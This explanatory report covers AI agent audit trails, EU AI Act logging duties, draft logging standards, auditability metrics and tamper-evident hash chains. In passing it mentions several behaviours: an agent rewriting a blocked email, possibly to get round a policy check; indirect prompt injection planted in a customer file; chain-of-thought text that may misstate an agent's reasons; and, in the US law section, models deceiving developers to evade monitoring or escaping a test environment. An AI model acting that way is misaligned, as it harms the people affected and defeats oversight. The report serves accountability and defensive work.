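# AI agent transparency: what governance rules require and what research cannot yet provide

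## What is an AI agent, and what records does it leave?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling tools that change things outside the system. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. A chatbot only answers, whereas an agent can also query a database, edit a file, pay an invoice or send an email. Each request an agent makes to outside software is a tool call.

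An agent is transparent to the extent that people can find out what it did, why, and on whose behalf. The company using the agent needs this information to correct mistakes, and so does anyone who has to enforce a rule against it or complain about it. Most of the information has to come from records, because agents often work for hours with nobody watching. Laws and technical standards increasingly require such records, but researchers are still working out how reliable they are.

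### How an agent runs

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a database or sending mail. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a tool call, which names a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The scaffold executes the call, appends the result to the text and returns the full text to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the run reaches a limit on time or length.

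Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give an everyday case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private information. In a fuller version of the case, a policy check stops the agent's first email and a human approves the second. With some invented detail, the run could look like this:

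1. An employee asks the agent to tell a customer why her refund is late.
2. The model reasons that it needs the customer's file and calls the database tool with her customer number. The tool returns the whole file, including the bank details of a second person on the account.
3. The model calls an outside payment service to look up the refund.
4. The model drafts an email and calls the email tool. A policy check, a program that inspects tool calls before they run, blocks it.
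5. The model rewrites the email and tries again. This time the check asks for human approval, and the employee clicks "approve".
6. The email tool sends the message, with the second person's bank details still in it.

Larger systems split such work between several agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a human delegates to a planner agent, the planner delegates to an executor agent, and the executor invokes a tool that calls another agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents and services through which authority passes to reach an action.

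### How long agents work, and how closely anyone watches

The email takes half a dozen steps, but agents now take on much longer jobs. The usual measure of these comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times their successes. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. By this measure, agents' abilities have grown exponentially. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that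 its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

According to METR, a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent can work alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The exact values are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves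 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Results from real work are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. An agent with a horizon well above eight hours should complete more than half of the tasks in each group. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the gap. METR's are mostly self-contained software problems with answers that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. OpenAI's rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

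The Russian technology site iXBT, citing OpenAI's data in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users, so use in a customer-service department, for example, may be quite different. Still, a person running 16 agents cannot follow each tool call as it happens and has to depend on the records the agents leave.

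### The records and their holders

Most software writes a log, a stored list of events. An agent's scaffold can also save a transcript, the full text of the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results from one run. An audit trail is a more demanding record, kept deliberately so that a third party can later reconstruct what the agent did, under which rules and on whose authority.

In the email case, the records that could make up an audit trail are held in several places. The table is based on a common arrangement in which the company rents access to a model that another firm runs.

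| Record | What it contains in the email case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The company's standing instructions and the employee's request | The company; the firm that runs the model receives a copy |
| Chain of thought | The model's stated reasons for opening the file and for rewriting the draft | The firm that runs the model, which may pass on the full text, a summary or nothing |
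| Tool calls with arguments and results | The customer number, the file that came back, the text of both drafts | Whoever operates the scaffold |
| Blocks and approvals | The refusal of the first draft and the employee's click | The company, or its supplier of approval software |
| Hand-offs | The planner's instruction to the executor, if two agents shared the job | The operator of each agent, for its own side |
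| Outside effects | The refund lookup and the delivered message | The payment service, the mail provider and the recipient |

A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines could hold every record except those in the last row. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider develops and markets an AI system, and the deployer, here the company, uses it under its own authority. A record that either one needs may be held by the other, or by a payment service that has no contract with the person who complained.

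Nian and colleagues treat this scattering as normal in deployment. Vendors may each hold a partial trace, and people routinely copy an agent's output into reports, emails or ticketing systems that strip out the data about how it was produced. If the employee pasted the agent's draft into an ordinary mail program, the sent message would not show that an agent had written it.

A single entry can also leave out too much. Nian and colleagues describe each step of a run by its kind of action, input, output, time and context. For the final email, the kind of action is "send email", the input is the address and the text, and the output is the mail server's confirmation. The context covers the state of any approval, the chain of callers and the phase of the run. Here it would include the earlier block, the employee's approval and that the agent was acting for that employee. Without the context, the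 entry would show only that an agent wrote and sent an email, but it would still look complete to a casual reader.

### What an investigator asks

When the complaint arrives, the company has to establish what happened, whether the agent followed the rules, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues base their account of auditing on these three questions, which they think cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems.

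To find out what happened, an investigator needs the content of each action as well as its name. A log might record that the agent called the database but leave out the query and the data that came back. The investigator could not tell from that log whether the bank details came from the database, the payment service or something the employee typed.

Compliance depends on the order of events. Suppose the company lets the agent read confidential files and email customers, but forbids it to send anything outside the company after opening a confidential file. If the agent opens a confidential file and then emails a customer, each step is permissible by itself, but the run as a whole breaks the rule. Tallam argues that conventional access control misses this kind of violation because it judges each request separately, without tracking what happened earlier in the session. The blocked first draft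 raises a similar difficulty, because unless the block is on record, the investigator won't know to ask whether the second email fixed the problem or merely got round the check.

The answer also depends on which rule the investigator applies. A program can test the rule "no email without prior approval" only if the record has a field for approvals. The email in the example passes that rule because the employee clicked the button, but it fails the rule the recipient cares about, that the company should not disclose other people's private information. Applying this second rule requires judging what the text reveals, and Nian and colleagues leave automating such judgements as an open problem.

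The immediate executor is the easiest link in the chain to find, but finding it seldom settles who is responsible. The email tool did what the call specified. The fault might lie with the employee who approved the message unread, whoever set up the database tool to return whole files, whoever wrote the policy check, or the provider of the agent. Tallam notes that authorisation software typically reduces a delegation chain to one member, usually the most recent caller, which discards the information an investigator would need to determine who was at fault.

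### Accountability, auditability and auditing

People often use these words interchangeably. Nian and colleagues keep them apart:

- **Accountability** is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations.
- **Auditability** is a property of the system. It produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible.
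- **Auditing** is the process of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the evidence.

The company in the example can start auditing the morning the complaint comes in, but it cannot make the previous day's run auditable, because no analysis can recover information that nobody recorded and that left no other trace. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, which range from whether the record contains the relevant actions to whether anyone could have altered it unnoticed.

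They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, given how they define accountability. Their definition is narrower than ordinary usage, in which an accountable party also has to answer for what went wrong. A law could make a company pay for any harmful email its agent sends, whatever the logs contain. The recipient would get compensation, but the company would still not know whether the agent broke a rule or which component to repair.

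Nian and colleagues argue that auditing will still matter even if models behave better, because many failures come from the model's surroundings, such as changed tools, outside services and hasty approvals. They add that even a perfectly aligned model can't be audited inside a badly instrumented system. Their point about surroundings seems right for the email, where a database tool that returned less data would have prevented the disclosure. However, they have not yet tested their framework by carrying out a complete audit, from evidence to verdict, on a deployed system.

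### What a record can be evidence of

A transcript of the run might contain the email tool's confirmation, the agent's reasoning that the customer needs the full account details, and a remark that the employee has agreed. The confirmation bears on whether an action occurred, the reasoning on why it occurred, and the remark on whose authority the agent had. An investigator needs different evidence for each, even though all three appear in the same file and look equally reliable.

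The best evidence that an action occurred comes from systems that do not depend on the model's own account of what it did. For an email, the scaffold's entry for the tool call, with its arguments and result, is good evidence. The mail provider's delivery log and the recipient's copy are better, since neither the agent nor the company produced them. The model's closing report that it sent the email is weak evidence, because a model can generate that report whether or not the call succeeded.

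The agent's chain of thought may explain why it put the bank details in the email, but the model generated that text, and it can leave out or misstate what drove the action. Investigators therefore need other evidence, starting with everything the model had read by that point. The customer's file might have contained a planted instruction to include all account details in any reply, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Investigators could also rerun the task without the suspect passage and see whether the email still includes the bank details. This would show what tends to change the agent's behaviour, but it would not prove why the agent acted as it did in the original run.

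Evidence of who authorized an agent's action has to come from the people and systems that granted the authority. This includes the employee's recorded click and the text on the screen at the time, the permissions the company gave the agent, and, where several agents took part, a record of each hand-off and its limits. Even a perfect log of actions and a perfectly honest chain of thought would not be enough. The model's remark that the employee has agreed is not an approval. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third party's software to fetch sensitive data. The log contains B's request but doesn't mention A. An investigator could use the log to prove that the request took place, and perhaps to work out why B made it, but not to identify who had asked for it.

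## What do laws and standards require the records to show?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on recording what an AI system does. They cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the agent that emailed the wrong bank details would probably not be one. If the company used the same agent to decide who gets credit, the rules would cover it, but only from December 2027. Outside the EU, most texts about agents' records are guidance, which companies can ignore without breaking a law.

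### The AI Act's duties

The Act does not mention agents. Its heaviest duties depend on what a system is used for. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Suppose a bank buys an agent to handle loan applications. The agent reads an application, queries a credit bureau, passes the affordability calculation to another agent and rejects the applicant. The supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer, and both must keep records.

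Article 12 contains the main requirement, that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime. As the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, the logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification (a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose);
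- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

The article prescribes no log format, and for most systems it does not specify which fields to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs of those systems must show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. This minimum does not apply to the bank's log, which has to name the employee who approved a rejection only if the approval is relevant to one of the three purposes.

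What a provider must log therefore depends on what counts as relevant. If a provider logs only the application and the final decision, the log omits the credit bureau's reply and the hand-off to the second agent, and nobody can tell later whether the agent looked up the wrong person. Such a log seems to fail the first purpose, but no authority has had to decide because the duty is not yet in force.

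Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it runs. They should be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Neither article specifies how much of a run the overseer has to see. A loan officer who sees only a recommended rejection can override it, but has no way to notice that the agent opened the wrong credit file.

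Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), financial firms can keep the logs with the records they already maintain for their regulators. The credit bureau is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so these articles don't cover its record of the query, although other laws may apply. An applicant who discovers the mistake after eight months might find that both companies have lawfully deleted their logs.

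Once the system is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is the closest the Act comes to mentioning agents that work together. Deployers are likely to hold much of this data, and Article 26 requires them to monitor the system and warn the provider and the authorities if they think it presents a risk.

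Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

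Article 73 requires more of the records than Article 12 does. A log of tool calls can show that the agent rejected an applicant, but showing that the agent's behaviour caused an unlawful pattern of rejections requires comparing many runs, and perhaps rerunning the agent with altered inputs. Preserving the system is also difficult if another company hosts and updates the agent's model, because the provider might be unable to reproduce the incident a week later even if it hasn't changed its own software.

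### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them when it took effect on 27 July. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the bank's, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the preamble, the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

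The postponement covers Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, to which the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that the Omnibus did not change the general date. Formally, then, providers of high-risk systems may already have to report serious incidents under Article 73. But the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed, and it is hard to see how an authority could enforce Article 73 before they take effect. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, which fits a start in December 2027 better than one in August 2026.

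Some agents may escape the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Suppliers of agents often replace the underlying model, add tools or rewrite the standing instructions, and the Omnibus does not settle which of these changes would be significant. If replacing the underlying model did not count as significant, a loan agent launched in November 2027 could run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires.

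### What the draft standards add

The Act leaves the contents of logs open, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Two drafts deal with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, and prEN 18229-1, a European one from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act.

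In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft. The European draft had entered public enquiry, when national bodies comment, on 28 May. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the series that includes prEN 18229-1, lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 30 May 2027. The European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970 is due on 14 June 2027, although ISO could publish its own version earlier. If CEN keeps to its dates, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the finished logging standards before the duties start. The first standard to gain harmonised status under the Act was one on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December.

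The European draft has the clearest statement so far of what the logs should prove. In the context of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank's agent could pass both checks and still reject the wrong person. The definition doesn't mention establishing whose authority the agent acted on, which was the hardest of the investigator's questions in the email case. It also doesn't include the deployer or the applicant among those who might need to reconstruct what happened.

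Elsewhere the draft is stricter than the Act. Providers would have to base the level of traceability on the harm their system could do. If that harm could be irreversible, they would have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months. The definition of an event also includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing human approval could count as an event to log. But the draft's examples of events are mostly sensor readings, device states, processor use and prediction accuracy, which are more relevant to a system that classifies inputs than to an agent that sends emails and delegates work.

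ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that national bodies voted on last winter, comes nearer to agents. Its possible sources of log data include hand-offs of decisions between AI systems and communication between a system and its components. The events that trigger an entry fall into three groups:

- normal operation, including errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes;
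- automated monitoring, which might detect bias or a drift in the model's behaviour;
- human oversight.

The draft does not require a fixed structure. The provider chooses which events to log based on risk. It must explain and justify that choice in the technical documentation, along with matters such as timestamp accuracy and what the system does when log storage is full. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

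In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The draft uses "should" for some of the information an investigator most needs. It recommends that log entries carry timestamps and, where technically feasible, follow the order of events. An investigator needs that order to check whether an agent broke a rule such as "send nothing outside after opening a confidential file". The draft requires links between related entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible.

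VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists what the draft would require each log to contain. Most of the list concerns failures, such as error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. It also includes context, such as times, component names and, where privacy permits, user identities. In the email case, nothing failed in this sense. The database returned the file, the employee clicked "approve" and the mail server accepted the message. A log made up largely of error details might record the blocked first version of the email and show nothing wrong with the second. Revealing the disclosure would require storing the text of the email and the contents of the file, which would create a second copy of the same private data.

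According to Valín (2026), in *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, Spain's AI supervisor has published a guide to logging under the Act without waiting for the harmonised standards. A national guide can help providers prepare, but following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

### Which agents fall outside the high-risk category

Agents that screen job applicants or price health insurance are high-risk under the EU AI Act, but answering customers, writing software, booking travel and searching documents are not on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. Help Net Security's statement to developers that their agent is "probably high-risk" is therefore a poor guide to agents in general. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the Act's lowest tier, minimal risk. Agents that talk to people also have to meet the Act's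 disclosure rules, in force since August 2026, but telling customers they are dealing with a machine does not create a record of what the machine did.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would require the company in the email case to document the disclosure of the bank details as a personal data breach, including its facts and effects. But the company could do this without keeping the transcript that shows why the agent included the bank details.

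Among the listed uses, Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Help Net Security thinks providers will struggle to show this for agents that use tools and then act without human involvement. That seems right for the bank's agent, which rejects applicants, but it might be wrong for an agent that only sorts their documents into folders. A provider that relies on the exemption still has to document its reasoning and register the system. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on where the boundary lies.

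General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same product can answer emails in one company and rank job applicants in another. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties, including automatic logging. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. An agent vendor can therefore avoid this duty by including such a prohibition in its terms. A customer who ignores the prohibition would have to produce logs from software it did not build, and possibly from a model whose chain of thought it cannot see.

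The Omnibus gives regulators one useful power that also covers agents outside the high-risk category. It puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems whose model and application come from the same company or group, which probably includes many of the agents that large AI developers sell. The AI Office can order these companies to retain all data and documents it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and to give it access to their systems and explain them. An order to retain records can't recover transcripts that were never saved.

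### Agents under test inside AI companies

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 12's logging requirement therefore doesn't apply to an agent that a developer is evaluating in a closed test environment before release, regardless of how capable the agent is or what it does there.

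The exclusion does not cover all internal use at an AI company, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. OpenAI's coding agents do a large share of the company's research tasks. This is real work rather than testing, so the exclusion probably would not cover similar use in the EU. Article 12 still would not require logs, because writing research code is not a high-risk use. An internal agent would need them only if the company used it for something on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as screening its own job applicants.

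The Act's rules for general-purpose models also cover some of this work. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to document adversarial testing and to track and report serious incidents. A provider could probably meet the testing requirement with a written account of its methods and results, without keeping a record of each tool call.

The rules are less clear if an agent gets out of its test environment and affects another company's systems. The developer did not intend a test in real-world conditions, so the exception for such tests does not obviously apply, even though the effects would be real. Most developers presumably log their evaluations anyway, since the results would be of little use otherwise. But when logging is voluntary, developers choose what to record and how long to keep it, so an outside investigator has no guaranteed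 minimum to rely on.

### Law and guidance elsewhere

In the United States, the binding state laws require developers to report incidents but don't prescribe a log of agents' actions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both laws depend on good records, because a developer can report only what it notices. They apply to companies that develop frontier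 models, not to those that only use them, such as banks.

At the federal level, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. One of NIST's centres is studying how to identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, compares a wider range of rules and guidance on managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The OECD's AI Principles, which are not legally binding, call for records that allow people to analyse and question a system's outcomes. Under China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, operators of large-model services should log system and user activity. CNCERT/CC, the country's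 computer emergency centre, recommends a complete log-audit mechanism for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Both Chinese documents are guidance. China's binding rule, in the older and more general Cybersecurity Law, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

Other guidance focuses on identifying agents. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI recommends extending identity management to agents, so that an organisation can track each one and establish who is accountable for it. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China proposes a central register where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. These measures would help an investigator determine who is responsible, a question Article 12 does not address.

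Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on a baseline of audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. The texts they cite support only part of this. Article 12 requires automatic recording but, as Help Net Security points out, not tamper-proof logs. (Its author is developing a tool for signing logs, and so has an interest in the gap.) The passages from the OECD and the two Chinese bodies do not mention tampering either. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 would have organisations identify their needs for protecting log integrity, but it lists tampering checks only as something logging can include. In the companion report, support for tamper-evident logs comes mainly from companies such as IBM and Alibaba Cloud.

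There is better evidence of agreement on the aim, which is that someone should be able to reconstruct what an agent did. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues call convergence on agents "thinner" than in more established areas of AI risk and describe their findings as exploratory.

Their advice goes well beyond the binding rules. They want developers to log not only inputs, tool calls and results, but also rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A developer can save a model's description of that influence, but the description may be inaccurate. The logs also become a target for attackers because they contain users' inputs and sensitive details of tool calls.

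The gaps they identify are mostly in systems with several agents. Risk management for these systems, and for the supply chains behind agents, is still at the research stage. Some agents exist only for a single task, so giving them a lasting identity is impractical. Where agents work across organisations, the companion report makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. This works when one company runs both the planning agent and the agent that carries out the plan. But when a customer's purchasing agent negotiates directly with a shop's sales agent, there may be no coordinator to maintain the trail.

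The table lists the main duties and what companies would need to be able to do to meet them. The EU rows apply to high-risk systems, except for the row on the AI Office's retention orders.

| Duty | Technical ability it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic event logs | Capturing every relevant event, including across changes of model and tools | The format and most fields; whether to record tool arguments, hand-offs and approvals; protection against tampering |
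| Article 13: instructions for interpreting logs | Producing logs that a deployer can connect to the agent's behaviour | How much the deployer must be able to understand, and whether that includes the model's reasoning |
| Article 14: human oversight | Showing a person enough of a run, early enough to intervene | Which steps need review, and how many agents one person may oversee |
| Articles 19 and 26: retention for at least six months | Storing logs securely at both provider and deployer | How to obtain and combine records that other companies hold |
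| Articles 26 and 72: monitoring in use | Detecting problems from data spread across many deployers | How thorough the analysis must be; the Commission's guidance is due by September 2027 |
| Article 73: reporting and investigating serious incidents | Linking harm to the system within days, and preserving the system for study | How strong the evidence of cause must be; what to do when another company updates the model |
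| AI Office retention orders | Finding and preserving existing data on demand | Which records companies should have made beforehand |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act: incident reports | Noticing that a serious incident has occurred | Which records of agents' actions to keep |
| OECD, Chinese, Singaporean and NIST guidance | Reconstructing an agent's actions and identifying the agent | In most cases the format and retention period, and any penalty for ignoring the advice |

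## Can an agent's actions be recorded completely and protected from tampering?

A company can protect its logs so that later changes are detectable, and this usually takes well under a millisecond per entry. Showing that a log is complete is much harder, because an action that was never recorded leaves no trace in the log. Article 12 of the AI Act lets providers determine which events are relevant, so an intact log can still lack what an investigator needs.

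### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues say an auditor has to determine what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. They tie each of these findings to a different property of the record. They call these properties the five dimensions of auditability and give two metrics for each.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know | Metrics |
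|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity: the average share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context, such as retries, blocks, approvals and hand-offs | Phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: the number of steps, or the time, in the missing phases |
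| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | Decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle. Detection latency: the time from a violation until someone can establish it from the record |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a fully recoverable chain of responsibility. Chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
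| Evidence integrity | Whether the evidence is trustworthy | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries). Verification cost: the time it takes to check the whole record |

Relevant actions are those a company's rules could apply to, such as tool calls, file changes, approvals and delegations. The metrics come in pairs because one can look good while the other is poor. A phase coverage of 0.9 could mean the log is missing a phase with one step or a phase with a thousand, and only the gap burden would show which.

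A run counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on each of seven metrics. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, have no threshold because they describe how convenient an audit is. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the seven thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable while keeping very different logs.

### A worked example

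To illustrate the metrics with invented figures, suppose the company from the email case has its agent answer a morning's refund complaints. The agent takes 20 relevant actions in one run, and the log contains 18 of them, so action coverage is 18/20, or 0.9.

An investigator needs six fields to reconstruct an action: the tool, the target system, the time, the arguments, the result and any error. The nine entries for refunds, emails and approvals have all six. The nine entries for database queries have only the tool, the target and the time. The entries therefore have an average of 4.5 of the 6 fields, which gives a record fidelity of 0.75. This figure excludes the two actions missing from the log. With those included, the log has 81 of the 120 necessary fields, or 67.5%.

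The company also has eight rules that a program should be able to check against the log. The log can settle five of them, a decidability rate of 0.625. It cannot settle the other three:

- only two named supervisors may approve refunds above €500;
- no employee may approve a message that they requested themselves;
- the agent may not send anything outside the company after opening a confidential file.

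The log records when somebody clicked "approve" but not who did, so both approval rules are undecidable. The rule about confidential files is also undecidable, because no field marks a file as confidential. If the company adds the approver's identity to its approval entries, seven of the eight rules become decidable in future runs, and the rate rises to 0.875. Coverage and fidelity do not change, because the approver is not one of the six fields.

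A program checking a decidable rule can still give a wrong answer if the log is incomplete. Two actions are missing from this log, and one of them might be a refund that nobody approved. The program would report that the agent complied, but it would have shown only that no recorded refund broke the rule.

### Why one missing field matters so much

Nian and colleagues state a proposition about structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. Checking such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the result is undecidable because the record is insufficient to tell. According to the proposition, the result is undecidable if even one field the rule needs is missing from the record of every step of the run that could supply evidence about the rule.

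The proof takes a few lines, because deciding the rule requires each field in F to appear somewhere in the evidence. Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. In practice, it means that more logging of the same kind does not help. A company could store a million entries without approvers' names and still be unable to check any rule about who may approve what, including rules on seniority, training and conflicts of interest. The company chooses which fields to record when it designs the log format, usually before it knows what a regulator or an injured customer will ask.

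The proposition covers only what the audit record itself can settle. An investigator might still identify the approver from the company's login records.

### When a gap looks like an uneventful run

If the log in the email case shows one email and no blocked draft, either the policy check blocked nothing or it blocked a draft and the logging software failed to record the block. The log would be identical in both cases.

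Phase coverage does not resolve the ambiguity, because calculating it requires knowing which phases took place. An investigator usually lacks this information, although engineers running a test have it. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software could write a marker whenever a phase begins or ends, though they consider the measurement problem unsolved. With such markers, the policy check would leave an entry even when it found no problem, so a missing entry would be a warning sign.

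Markers still depend on the logging software working correctly. Comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps is a stronger test. For example, the mail provider's delivery log would show an email that the agent's log left out, but not the blocked draft, which never left the company.

*Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls against signed permissions, includes a plan for measuring how complete its logs are. Testers would restart the checking software and interrupt the service that makes its decisions, then calculate what share of the calls observed by the receiving systems had a matching log entry. The target is 100%, and any gap would count as a defect. The plan has not yet produced results.

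### How hash chains and signatures work

Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a small software library that links log entries into a hash chain:

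1. The software combines the first entry with a fixed starting value, computes the hash of the two and stores it with the entry.
2. It combines each later entry with the hash of the entry before it, and stores the hash of that combination. If eₙ is the nth entry, its hash is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function.
3. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation from the beginning and compares each result with the stored hash.
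4. If someone has changed the address in entry 40, the hash of that entry no longer matches. If they replace that hash too, entry 41 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log can get round this by recomputing every hash after the change. Digital signatures make such a forgery harder. The logging software signs each entry's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the secret key cannot sign the altered entries.

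Nian and colleagues rate the integrity of logs on a four-level scale: unprotected (level 0), accepting only additions (level 1), hash-chained (level 2) and signed (level 3). The rating does not depend on who holds the signing key. A company that signs its own log can also rewrite and re-sign it, so an outsider who distrusts the company needs more than a signature. The usual remedy is to regularly deposit recent hashes with someone the company does not control.

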